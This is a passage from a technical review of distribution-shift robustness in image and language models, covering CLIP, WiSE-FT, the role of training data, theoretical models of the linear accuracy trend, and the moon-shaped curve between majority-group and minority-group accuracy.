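Several attempts to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning failed. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness, which is evidence against simple forgetting as the cause of the loss. Training on the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy. Gradually removing the easy images during training did not help either.

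### CLIP and weight averaging

The best-known models above the line are the CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture's numerical representation is similar to its own caption's and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph zero-shot, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the caption whose representation is closest to the image's.

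*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts. All the CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only there. Andreassen and colleagues found some support for this in a model with no language component. Their zero-shot BiT network, pretrained on JFT, matched CLIP's effective robustness, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

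Zero-shot CLIP was less accurate on ImageNet than a fine-tuned model, so developers had a reason to fine-tune it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured the cost and proposed a remedy, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for a number between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracies for a large CLIP model, and the averaged version uses α = 0.5.

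| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A cover only some of the ImageNet classes, so their scores are not directly comparable with the first row. Fine-tuning did more harm here than in the BiT experiments, lowering OOD accuracy outright on four of the five shifted sets, by as much as 12 points. The averaged model beat both of the models it was averaged from on every test set.

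It is surprising that averaging the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version works, because averaging two networks trained separately from random starts usually gives a network no better than chance. A fine-tuned network seems to stay close enough to its starting point that the weights in between still perform well. The benefit is easier to understand when only the last layer changes, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' output scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the combined prediction where it was more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues leave the explanation for whole networks open.

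WiSE-FT also improved on ordinary fine-tuning on six other shifts, by 6.2 points on the wildlife photographs and 3.5 on the satellite images, while losing at most 0.3 points of ID accuracy. Models fine-tuned the ordinary way with two different learning rates could differ by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by 8 points under shift, so ID accuracy was a poor guide to which settings to use.

### What in the training data matters

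CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and the early results could not show which one made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-caption pairs together and pushes others apart. Earlier experiments on random subsets of ImageNet had already suggested that the number of images alone was not the cause.

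To isolate the effect of the captions, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images and text using CLIP's method, and another with the same image architecture on the images and their class labels. On most shifts the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Since the images were identical, this is good evidence that captions alone do not lift a model above the line. The comparison was made at low accuracy, though, since the best caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet.

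A second experiment used the kind of images that had produced robust models but removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

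The other two candidates did no better. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Fang and colleagues describe the helpful distribution as more diverse, but their experiments swap one dataset for another without varying diversity alone. The gain in robustness might therefore come from variety in general, or from training on the kinds of images that appear in the "shifted" test sets.

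For drawings and paintings, the second explanation accounts for most of the effect. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train CLIP models. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated collection, about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of about 57 million pictures with different contents and tested it on cleaned test sets.

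| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs of the same kind would probably not close the gap. Training on photographs did help to some extent, since networks that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

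An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed near-copies of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well. However, the pruned data still contained about 11 million renditions, so CLIP was still trained on many sketches other than the removed copies.

The network trained without renditions had as much effective robustness as the others on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain ordinary photographs. Exposure to renditions therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage on these datasets.

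### The choice of ID test set

Part of that remaining advantage may come from how researchers measure it. Effective robustness compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet is in-distribution for only some of them.

In a hypothetical case, a model trained on ImageNet scores 70% on an ImageNet test set and 50% on a YFCC test set, while a model trained on YFCC scores 50% on the ImageNet test set and 70% on the YFCC one. Both score 55% on a third dataset. The YFCC model looks more robust when ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis, because it reaches the same OOD accuracy from an ID accuracy 20 points lower. Putting YFCC accuracy on that axis instead makes the ImageNet model look more robust. Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models tested on ImageNetV2.

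Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit and a regression supplies w₁, w₂ and b. Instead of a line, the baseline is now a plane.

The team fitted such planes to about a hundred models per comparison, some trained on ImageNet, some on YFCC or LAION, and some on mixtures. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so they built test sets for them by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The table shows average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

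| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as only ID set | Two ID sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 points | 0.07 points |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The ImageNet models have negative values in the third column because the baseline was fitted to all the models together. The gap between LAION and ImageNet models shrinks from 11 points to almost zero, and the gap between YFCC and ImageNet models shrinks from about 4 points to 0.7. The fit also improves, with R² rising from 0.22 to 0.98 for the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R.

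Some of this improvement is built into the method, because adding a second predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit. Accuracy on LAION relative to ImageNet also partly reveals which dataset a model was trained on, so the regression can use it to account for the difference between the groups. This is less of a concern because models trained on mixtures fall between the groups and still lie close to the plane. Models left out of the fit provide a better check. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, adding the second predictor reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models treated with WiSE-FT after pretraining on LAION kept 4.7 of their 8.3 points on average, and 10.2 points on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

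A value of zero means that the LAION models' accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from their accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains some drawings too. The LAION models are still much better at recognizing sketches, and this higher OOD accuracy is useful to someone choosing a model to deploy. But the result weakens the claim that CLIP training produces some general resistance to shift beyond what its data would lead one to expect. The method requires test sets that match the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP, whose training data are private.

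More recent work on language models also points to data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, replaced accuracy with loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they related a model's loss on one dataset, L_x, to its loss on another, L_y, by the curve

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into units, or switching from Llama to Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect.

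The team retrained models, changing one factor at a time, but the main models they trained had only about 420 million parameters. Their main plots put loss on the FineWeb-Edu dataset on the horizontal axis for every model, including those trained on other text. They report that this choice does not affect the results, but Shi and colleagues' objection applies to any single axis. A shifted curve shows that the balance between two losses depends on the training data, but this alone does not show that one dataset is better for generalization. The finding about architecture is safer because the models compared were trained on the same text.

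### From one shift to another

The image studies already give reason to doubt that effective robustness is a general property of a model, which would usually put a model above the line on other shifts if it was above the line on one. The fine-tuned BiT network was on the line for ImageNetV2 but above it for ObjectNet, and CLIP trained without renditions kept its advantage on photographs but lost much of it on drawings.

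In tests on a wider range of data, CLIP's robustness also varied with the type of shift. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP had more effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, but was generally no more robust on the benchmark's other tests. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to propose image corruptions likely in a given setting. The robustness of CLIP-like models varied substantially across six such settings.

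Tissue slides are an extreme case. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored 50.5% on slides from the familiar hospitals and 51.6% on slides from the new one. Its accuracy didn't fall under the shift because it was already close to chance.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this question directly in language models. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on 32 to 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested each model on the dataset it was learning and on seven others, including three adversarial sets built to defeat simple shortcuts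 or to fool earlier models.

Scores on different test sets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the team fitted a curve f that predicts the score on each OOD set from the ID score, and kept the remainder at each checkpoint t:

e_t = OOD score_t − f(ID score_t)

This measure is close to effective robustness, except that its baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of a collection of other models. The remainders, which are the differences between actual and expected performance, were then correlated for every pair of OOD sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do so on the other.

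The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern, and the same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow with model size, and they were similar whether the models were trained on SNLI or MNLI. Accuracy also varied between test sets. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of misleading paraphrases on which guessing gives 50%.

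The study is narrower than its title suggests. It tracks how accuracy fluctuates while a single model is fine-tuned, so it can show that a checkpoint with unusually high accuracy on one test set is not reliably good on another. Because pretraining is fixed within each run, the study cannot show whether pretraining on broader data would improve accuracy on many test sets at once. The researchers also could not establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test data.

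Near-chance scores are another weakness. With 128 training examples, the OPT models stayed within about four points of 50% on PAWS and on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. Their remainders on those sets are probably mostly noise, which would produce weak correlations, positive or negative. This objection applies less to the largest OLMo2 model, which reached 69.6% on PAWS and 73.9% on WNLI after training on SNLI, but the OLMo2 results show no clear trend either.

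## Mathematical models of the linear trend

Standard theory on distribution shift allows a linear trend but does not predict one. It limits how much a model's accuracy can change:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

D is the training distribution, D′ is the shifted distribution, f is a model, and d is a distance between distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under D and D′. With this distance, f's accuracies on D and D′ differ by at most d(D, D′), because accuracy is the probability of one such event, that f labels an example correctly.

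The bound confines models to a band around the diagonal but does not restrict where in the band they fall. The ResNet whose accuracy fell from 93.5% on CIFAR-10 to 85.2% on CIFAR-10.1 shows that d is at least 0.083 for that shift, leaving sampling error aside. Even if d were exactly 0.083, another network with 93.5% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 85.2% to 100%. The bound therefore allows a linear trend but does not imply one. Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when it is close to ID accuracy, whereas in their survey it was predictable even though it was much lower.

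### One number per model

Recht and colleagues proposed the first model of the linear trend alongside the first CIFAR-10 re-collection. They supposed that the original and new test sets mix easy and hard images in different proportions, and that a classifier's accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones. Its accuracies on the two test sets are then linear functions of each other. They offered the model as an illustration rather than the true explanation. By assuming a linear relationship between easy and hard accuracy, it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It also predicts a line on raw axes, although a line usually fits better on probit axes.

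Their ImageNet study replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each image has a hardness h, which follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each model has a skill k. If the model labels an image correctly with probability Φ(k − h), its accuracy on the whole test set is

acc = Φ((k − m) / √(1 + s²))

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of k. This also holds for a shifted test set, with a different m and s, so the two probits are linearly related. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what "hardness" corresponds to in an image.

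Both models describe each classifier with a single number. If that number determines both accuracies, all classifiers must lie on one curve, and the remaining assumptions only make the curve straight. It is harder to explain why thousands of different classifiers would differ in only one respect that affects these accuracies.

### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues derive such a number from assumptions about the data. In their model there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an example x is a list of d numbers. Within a class, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

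μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The constants α, β and γ are positive, and Δ is a unit vector in a random direction. An α below 1 moves the classes closer together, a γ above 1 adds noise, and βΔ moves the class means in a direction unrelated to the original difference between them.

A linear classifier with weights θ computes the weighted sum θᵀx and predicts its sign. It is right when y·θᵀx is positive. On the original data, this quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

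acc_D = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ))

Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives the accuracy on shifted data:

acc_D′ = Φ((α/γ) · θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖)

The probit undoes Φ, which leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The last term contains θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

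(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The team simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032, which gives a slope of 0.7. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, or 81.5% OOD accuracy. At 97.5% ID accuracy, the probit falls from 1.96 to 1.37, or 91.5% OOD accuracy. The last term typically shifts a classifier's OOD accuracy by about 0.05 probit units, which is a little over one percentage point at 81.5%.

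The result holds however θ was trained, as long as training used no information about Δ. The loss function, regularization and amount of data can all vary, which matches the CIFAR-10 experiments, where changing them moved models along the line. In the simulation, nearest neighbours and random forests also followed the line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The theorem predicts the line's position less well. It predicts a line through the origin, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy should also have 50% OOD accuracy. If the ResNet's two CIFAR-10 scores set the slope of such a line, the best network in the same study, with 98.4% ID accuracy, should have scored about 93% on CIFAR-10.1, but it scored 95.5%. There was little reason to expect the line to pass through the origin, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but the theorem doesn't provide an alternative point.

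### Breaking the assumptions

The main assumption is that Δ is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows θ can point Δ directly against it. Miller and colleagues did this to one simulated classifier, using a Δ of length 0.03 instead of 1. This lowers the classifier's OOD probit by about 0.47, roughly ten times the typical effect of a full-length random Δ. A targeted classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have about 66% OOD accuracy instead of 81.5%. The linear trend broke down, most of all for the targeted classifier. ImageNet-A, a collection of images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, is a partial real-world analogue.

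Extra training data can have the opposite effect. The team added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution whose mean also included βΔ. This let the classifiers learn something about Δ, so their weights became related to it. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers trained with each amount of extra data roughly followed their own line. The theorem does not guarantee these lines, but they resemble the separate line that zero-shot ImageNet models form on the CIFAR-10 re-collections.

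The line also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Adding independent noise of variance τ² to every coordinate changes Σ to Σ + τ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The two probits then have the ratio

Φ⁻¹(acc_D) / Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = √(1 + τ²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ))

For the classifiers to fall on one line through the origin, this ratio must be the same for every θ, which happens only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise the loss of accuracy depends on which coordinates a classifier uses. In the team's simulation, most coordinates had variance 1/2 and a few had variance 1/200. With added noise of variance 1/8, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy drops to about 87% if it relies on the high-variance coordinates and to about 60% if it relies on the low-variance ones.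 In this setting, a penalty on the squared size of the weights does improve robustness, because it discourages heavy reliance on the low-variance coordinates. If the shift instead multiplies all of Σ by a constant, the classifiers still fall on one line.

This suggested a reason why Gaussian noise breaks the linear trend on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, but the noise is added to each pixel independently. Miller and colleagues therefore made a second version of the test set, using noise of similar strength with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images. Across the same models, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with the ordinary noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

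The experiment is good evidence because the theory predicted the result and the team changed only the noise. But it tested only one type of corruption. Noise with the covariance of photographs also has smooth blotches instead of speckles, and networks may handle blotches more uniformly for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Finally, the theorem's condition applies to linear classifiers working directly on the input, which most of the tested models were not.

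### The covariance condition inside networks

A deep network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer is a linear classifier that takes weighted sums of them. The Gaussian condition could therefore hold for the features even when it fails for the pixels. Kim, Sun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023). They compared ordinary networks with networks after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled test images, for example by recomputing the averages in its normalization layers.

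If a shift changes only the scale of a class's features, the cosine similarity between their means on clean and noisy images is 1, and so is the similarity between their covariances. In ordinary networks, the similarity averaged 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances. After adaptation with a method called TENT, the averages were 0.99 and 0.97, and the R² of the accuracy line rose from 0.39 to 1.0 (rounded).

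They also predicted the slope, which should be α/γ if only the scale changes. Both numbers can be estimated from the features. After the simplest form of adaptation, the average predicted slope was 0.751 and the measured one was 0.758. The match was looser in another test, which used networks saved at different points in training, with 0.782 predicted and 0.838 measured.

These measurements connect the theorem much more closely to real networks, but Kim and colleagues do not consider them a complete justification. The theorem compares classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each network learned its own. The predicted slope also varied between architectures, with a standard deviation of 0.075. At 90% ID accuracy, that variation alone would spread the networks' OOD accuracies by about 2.4 points in either direction, yet the networks fell almost exactly on one line.

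### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra make no assumption about the shape of the data. Their explanation starts from an earlier finding that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. In the ideal case, a more accurate model gets every image right that a less accurate one does. If three such models, A, B and C, are in increasing order of accuracy, B's lead over A is the share of images that B and C get right and A gets wrong, and C's lead over B is the share that only C gets right. If a shift multiplies both shares by the same factor, the three models stay on a straight line. The more the two factors differ, the further B can be from the line through A and C.

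Their theorem therefore needs two conditions. The first is dominance: the probability that the weaker of two models is right and the stronger one wrong must be small. The second is closeness. For any three models, consider each event in which some are right and others wrong. If such an event has probability p before the shift, its probability q afterwards must satisfy

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

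for some small δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂. This is much weaker than a small total variation distance, which restricts every possible event. Images that all three models get right, or all get wrong, do not matter, because a change in their share moves all three points up or down together.

Neither perfect ordering nor a small shift is enough alone to keep models close to the line. Three perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large enough shift, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line. If three models with the same starting accuracies instead make errors independently, a shift as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could put the middle one 16 points off. With perfect ordering, the same shift could put it at most 5.5 points off.

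Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The probability that the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. All the relevant events satisfied the closeness condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

The guarantee is loose. For models at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, with a dominance probability of up to 5%, it ensures only that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. The actual models lie within about one point of the probit line. On CIFAR-10.1, δ₂ must be as large as 1.7 to cover some rare events, which makes the formal guarantee poor even though the observed trend is very tight. Most of those events need a much smaller value, and the argument still holds with some violations. Mania and Sra also found that their tighter bounds happen to follow the probit curve closely, so the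 good probit fit may be a coincidence of how close the models come to the limits.

The analysis also describes two ways a model could leave the line. The model could classify different images correctly than earlier models did, or it could be right on a kind of image that becomes much more common after the shift. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP makes different errors from earlier models, but they did not test this guess. They also do not know why ordinary models are so similar, and suggest the training data or the types of model as possible causes.

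### Exact lines in high dimensions

Later work derives lines for trained models rather than for every possible linear classifier. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) study random-feature models, in which only the last, linear layer is trained. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function of them plus noise, and the shift changes only the inputs' covariance. They let the input dimension, the number of random features and the number of training examples grow together in fixed proportions, so they can compute the average squared error exactly.

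The errors then satisfy

OOD error = E₀ + s · ID error

where E₀ and s stay constant as the number of random features changes. The relation is exact under two conditions: the model has more random features than training examples, and training uses no ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights). A small penalty bends the line only slightly. With fewer features than examples, the relation is strongly curved.

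The theory also relates the slope s to the difficulty of the shift. A shift is "hard" if the new data vary relatively more in directions in which the training data varied little. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, s is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern for ImageNet accuracies, with a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images that human annotators readily agreed about. However, because s and E₀ generally depend on the amount of training data, the theorem doesn't explain why networks trained on 1,000 and on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images fall on the same line.

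LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, do allow the amount of data to vary, along with the loss function, the label noise and the strength of the penalty. They study linear models trained with a ridge penalty, again in the limit of many dimensions. Let r be the shifted data's average variance across the directions present in training, divided by its variance along the direction that determines the label. An r above 1 means a harder shift, with relatively more variation in directions that don't help. For squared error, an exact line exists only if r = 1. For classification, a fixed relation between the error rates R_ID and R_OOD exists for other values too. If the shifted data contain no new directions, it is

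ln tan(πR_OOD) = ln tan(πR_ID) + ½ ln r

This is a straight line with slope 1 on axes that closely resemble probit axes, except that they match the probit of twice the error rate, not of the accuracy. The difference matters for strong models. The table compares this formula, with r = 4, to the Gaussian model with slope 0.7.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, Gaussian model | OOD accuracy, ridge model |
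|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| 97.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 98.0% |

The two theories nearly agree at 90% but differ by more than 3 points at 99%. Both predict a line on suitably transformed axes, so a line in real data does not show which mechanism produced it.

If the shifted data do contain new directions, OOD error levels off above zero however accurate the model becomes on the original data. Logistic loss and hinge loss, two common training losses for classifiers, have no consistent relation between their ID and OOD values even in this simple setting, so the model with the lowest ID loss may not have the lowest OOD loss. With a penalty on the weights' absolute values instead of the ridge penalty, a relation is guaranteed only when r = 1.

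*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) extends the random-feature theory to disagreement, the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Disagreement can follow a line with the same slope as the error line but a different intercept, depending on what randomness the models share. A ridge penalty makes this line approximate, as it does for error.

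### Gaps between the theory and real networks

None of these theories lets researchers predict from a new dataset alone whether a line will appear. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why artificial fog and the switch to CINIC-10 preserve the line while Gaussian noise does not. The conditions that researchers have checked on real networks, such as matching class means or closeness, require labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and anyone who has those can plot the accuracies and look for the line directly.

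The high-dimensional results also leave out feature learning, because they cover only models with fixed features. In practice, different networks learn different features, and the theory then allows each network to follow its own curve. LeJeune and colleagues found such curves when they trained several networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, a harder collection. Their formula, with separate constants for each network, fitted most of the networks but not a ResNet-50. Several networks also lost accuracy on ARDIS for a time while still improving on MNIST, which the researchers attribute to features changing during training. By contrast, networks, random forests and nearest neighbours all fall on the same line on CIFAR-10 and its re-collections, and no theory yet derives this shared line from how the models learn.

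## The moon-shaped curve between majority-group and minority-group accuracy

Liang and colleagues found that the linear trend often fails under subpopulation shift, even though this kind of shift seems mild because the model has seen every group in training and only the proportions change. Their paper, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), is the published version of the one behind the earlier example of group mixtures. They plotted models' accuracy on a majority group against their accuracy on a minority group, and the points followed a bent curve, which they call the moon shape. Along part of the curve, models that do better on the majority do worse on the minority.

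### 500 models on each of six datasets

The team trained 500 image classifiers per dataset, one for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates (0.0001 to 0.01), five batch sizes (8 to 128 images per training step) and four training lengths (1, 5, 10 or 25 epochs). The settings follow AutoGluon, a program that automatically tries many models, so the sample resembles the models a user of such a program would choose from. The sample is much less varied than the one in the CIFAR-10 survey by Miller and colleagues. All five architectures are convolutional networks from two families, MobileNetV3 and ResNet, and all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

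Three of the datasets have a spurious correlation between the label and the group. In the other three, one group is rarer but the label does not depend on the group.

| Dataset | Task | Majority group | Minority group | Make-up of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors | Outdoors | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water background | Land background | 80% of waterbirds over water, 80% of landbirds over land |
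| Modified-CIFAR4 V1 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles | Animals | 90% of air images are airplanes, 90% of land images are horses |
| PACS | 7 classes | Photos | Cartoons | 1,200 photos, 600 cartoons |
| OfficeHome | 65 kinds of object | Product pictures | Clip art | 3,965 product pictures, 800 clip-art images |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V2 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles | Animals | 4,500 vehicles, 500 animals |

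The groups in the first three rows are easy to misread. Studies of Waterbirds usually count the images that break the correlation, such as landbirds over water, as the minority. Liang and colleagues instead divide the images by background alone, so the land group contains both landbirds, which fit the correlation, and waterbirds, which break it. The outdoor group in MetaShift also mixes the two, with many dogs and a few cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a model that called every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog would be right 88% of the time in both groups. Low accuracy on the minority group therefore doesn't directly show that a model relies on the background.

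"Majority" is also a loose term here. Liang and colleagues illustrate their method with a training set of 90% majority and 10% minority examples, but only Modified-CIFAR4 V2 is known to have that mix. In MetaShift, the share of indoor images cannot exceed 88%, and it would be 50% if there were as many cats as dogs.

The two versions of Modified-CIFAR4 allow the cleanest comparison between the kinds of dataset because they share the same task and the same four CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cars, birds and horses), with vehicles as the majority and animals as the minority. PACS and OfficeHome differ from the spurious datasets in many other ways, including the number of classes.

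### The shape of the curve

On the datasets with spurious correlations, as majority accuracy rises, minority accuracy falls to a low point and then climbs. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues warn that before this turning point, a model with higher overall accuracy may be worse on the minority group. On the datasets with a rare group but no spurious correlation, the curve bends only slightly, and models with higher overall accuracy tend to be better on the minority group too.

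The table shows five invented models on a curve of the first kind. The last two columns assume the illustrative 90/10 training mix and a test set split evenly between the groups.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| B | 80% | 52% | 77.2% | 66.0% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| D | 95% | 58% | 91.3% | 76.5% |
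| E | 98% | 72% | 95.4% | 85.0% |

The points lie close to a single curve. Liang and colleagues had expected models to do worse on the minority than on the majority, but that only requires the points to lie somewhere below the diagonal. As with the linear trend, accuracy on one set of images predicts accuracy on another, though here the relation is curved.

The team uses a thought experiment to show that the data don't force models onto such a curve. For each image, a program flips a biased coin and uses one model's answer for heads and another's for tails. If heads has probability p, the program's accuracy on any group is p times the first model's accuracy plus (1 − p) times the second's, so varying p traces a straight line between the two models. Mixing A and E with a fair coin gives 84% accuracy on the majority group and 66% on the minority group, while the curve reaches only about 51%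 minority accuracy at the same majority accuracy. The mixture has no practical use, since E is better on both groups, but it shows that classifiers above the curve are possible and that ordinary training doesn't produce them.

### From group accuracies to ID and OOD accuracy

In the illustrative mixes, the majority group makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. Suppose a new model raises majority accuracy from 90% to 95% while minority accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. ID accuracy rises from 87% to 90.5%, but OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%, so someone choosing by ID accuracy alone would pick the model with lower OOD accuracy.

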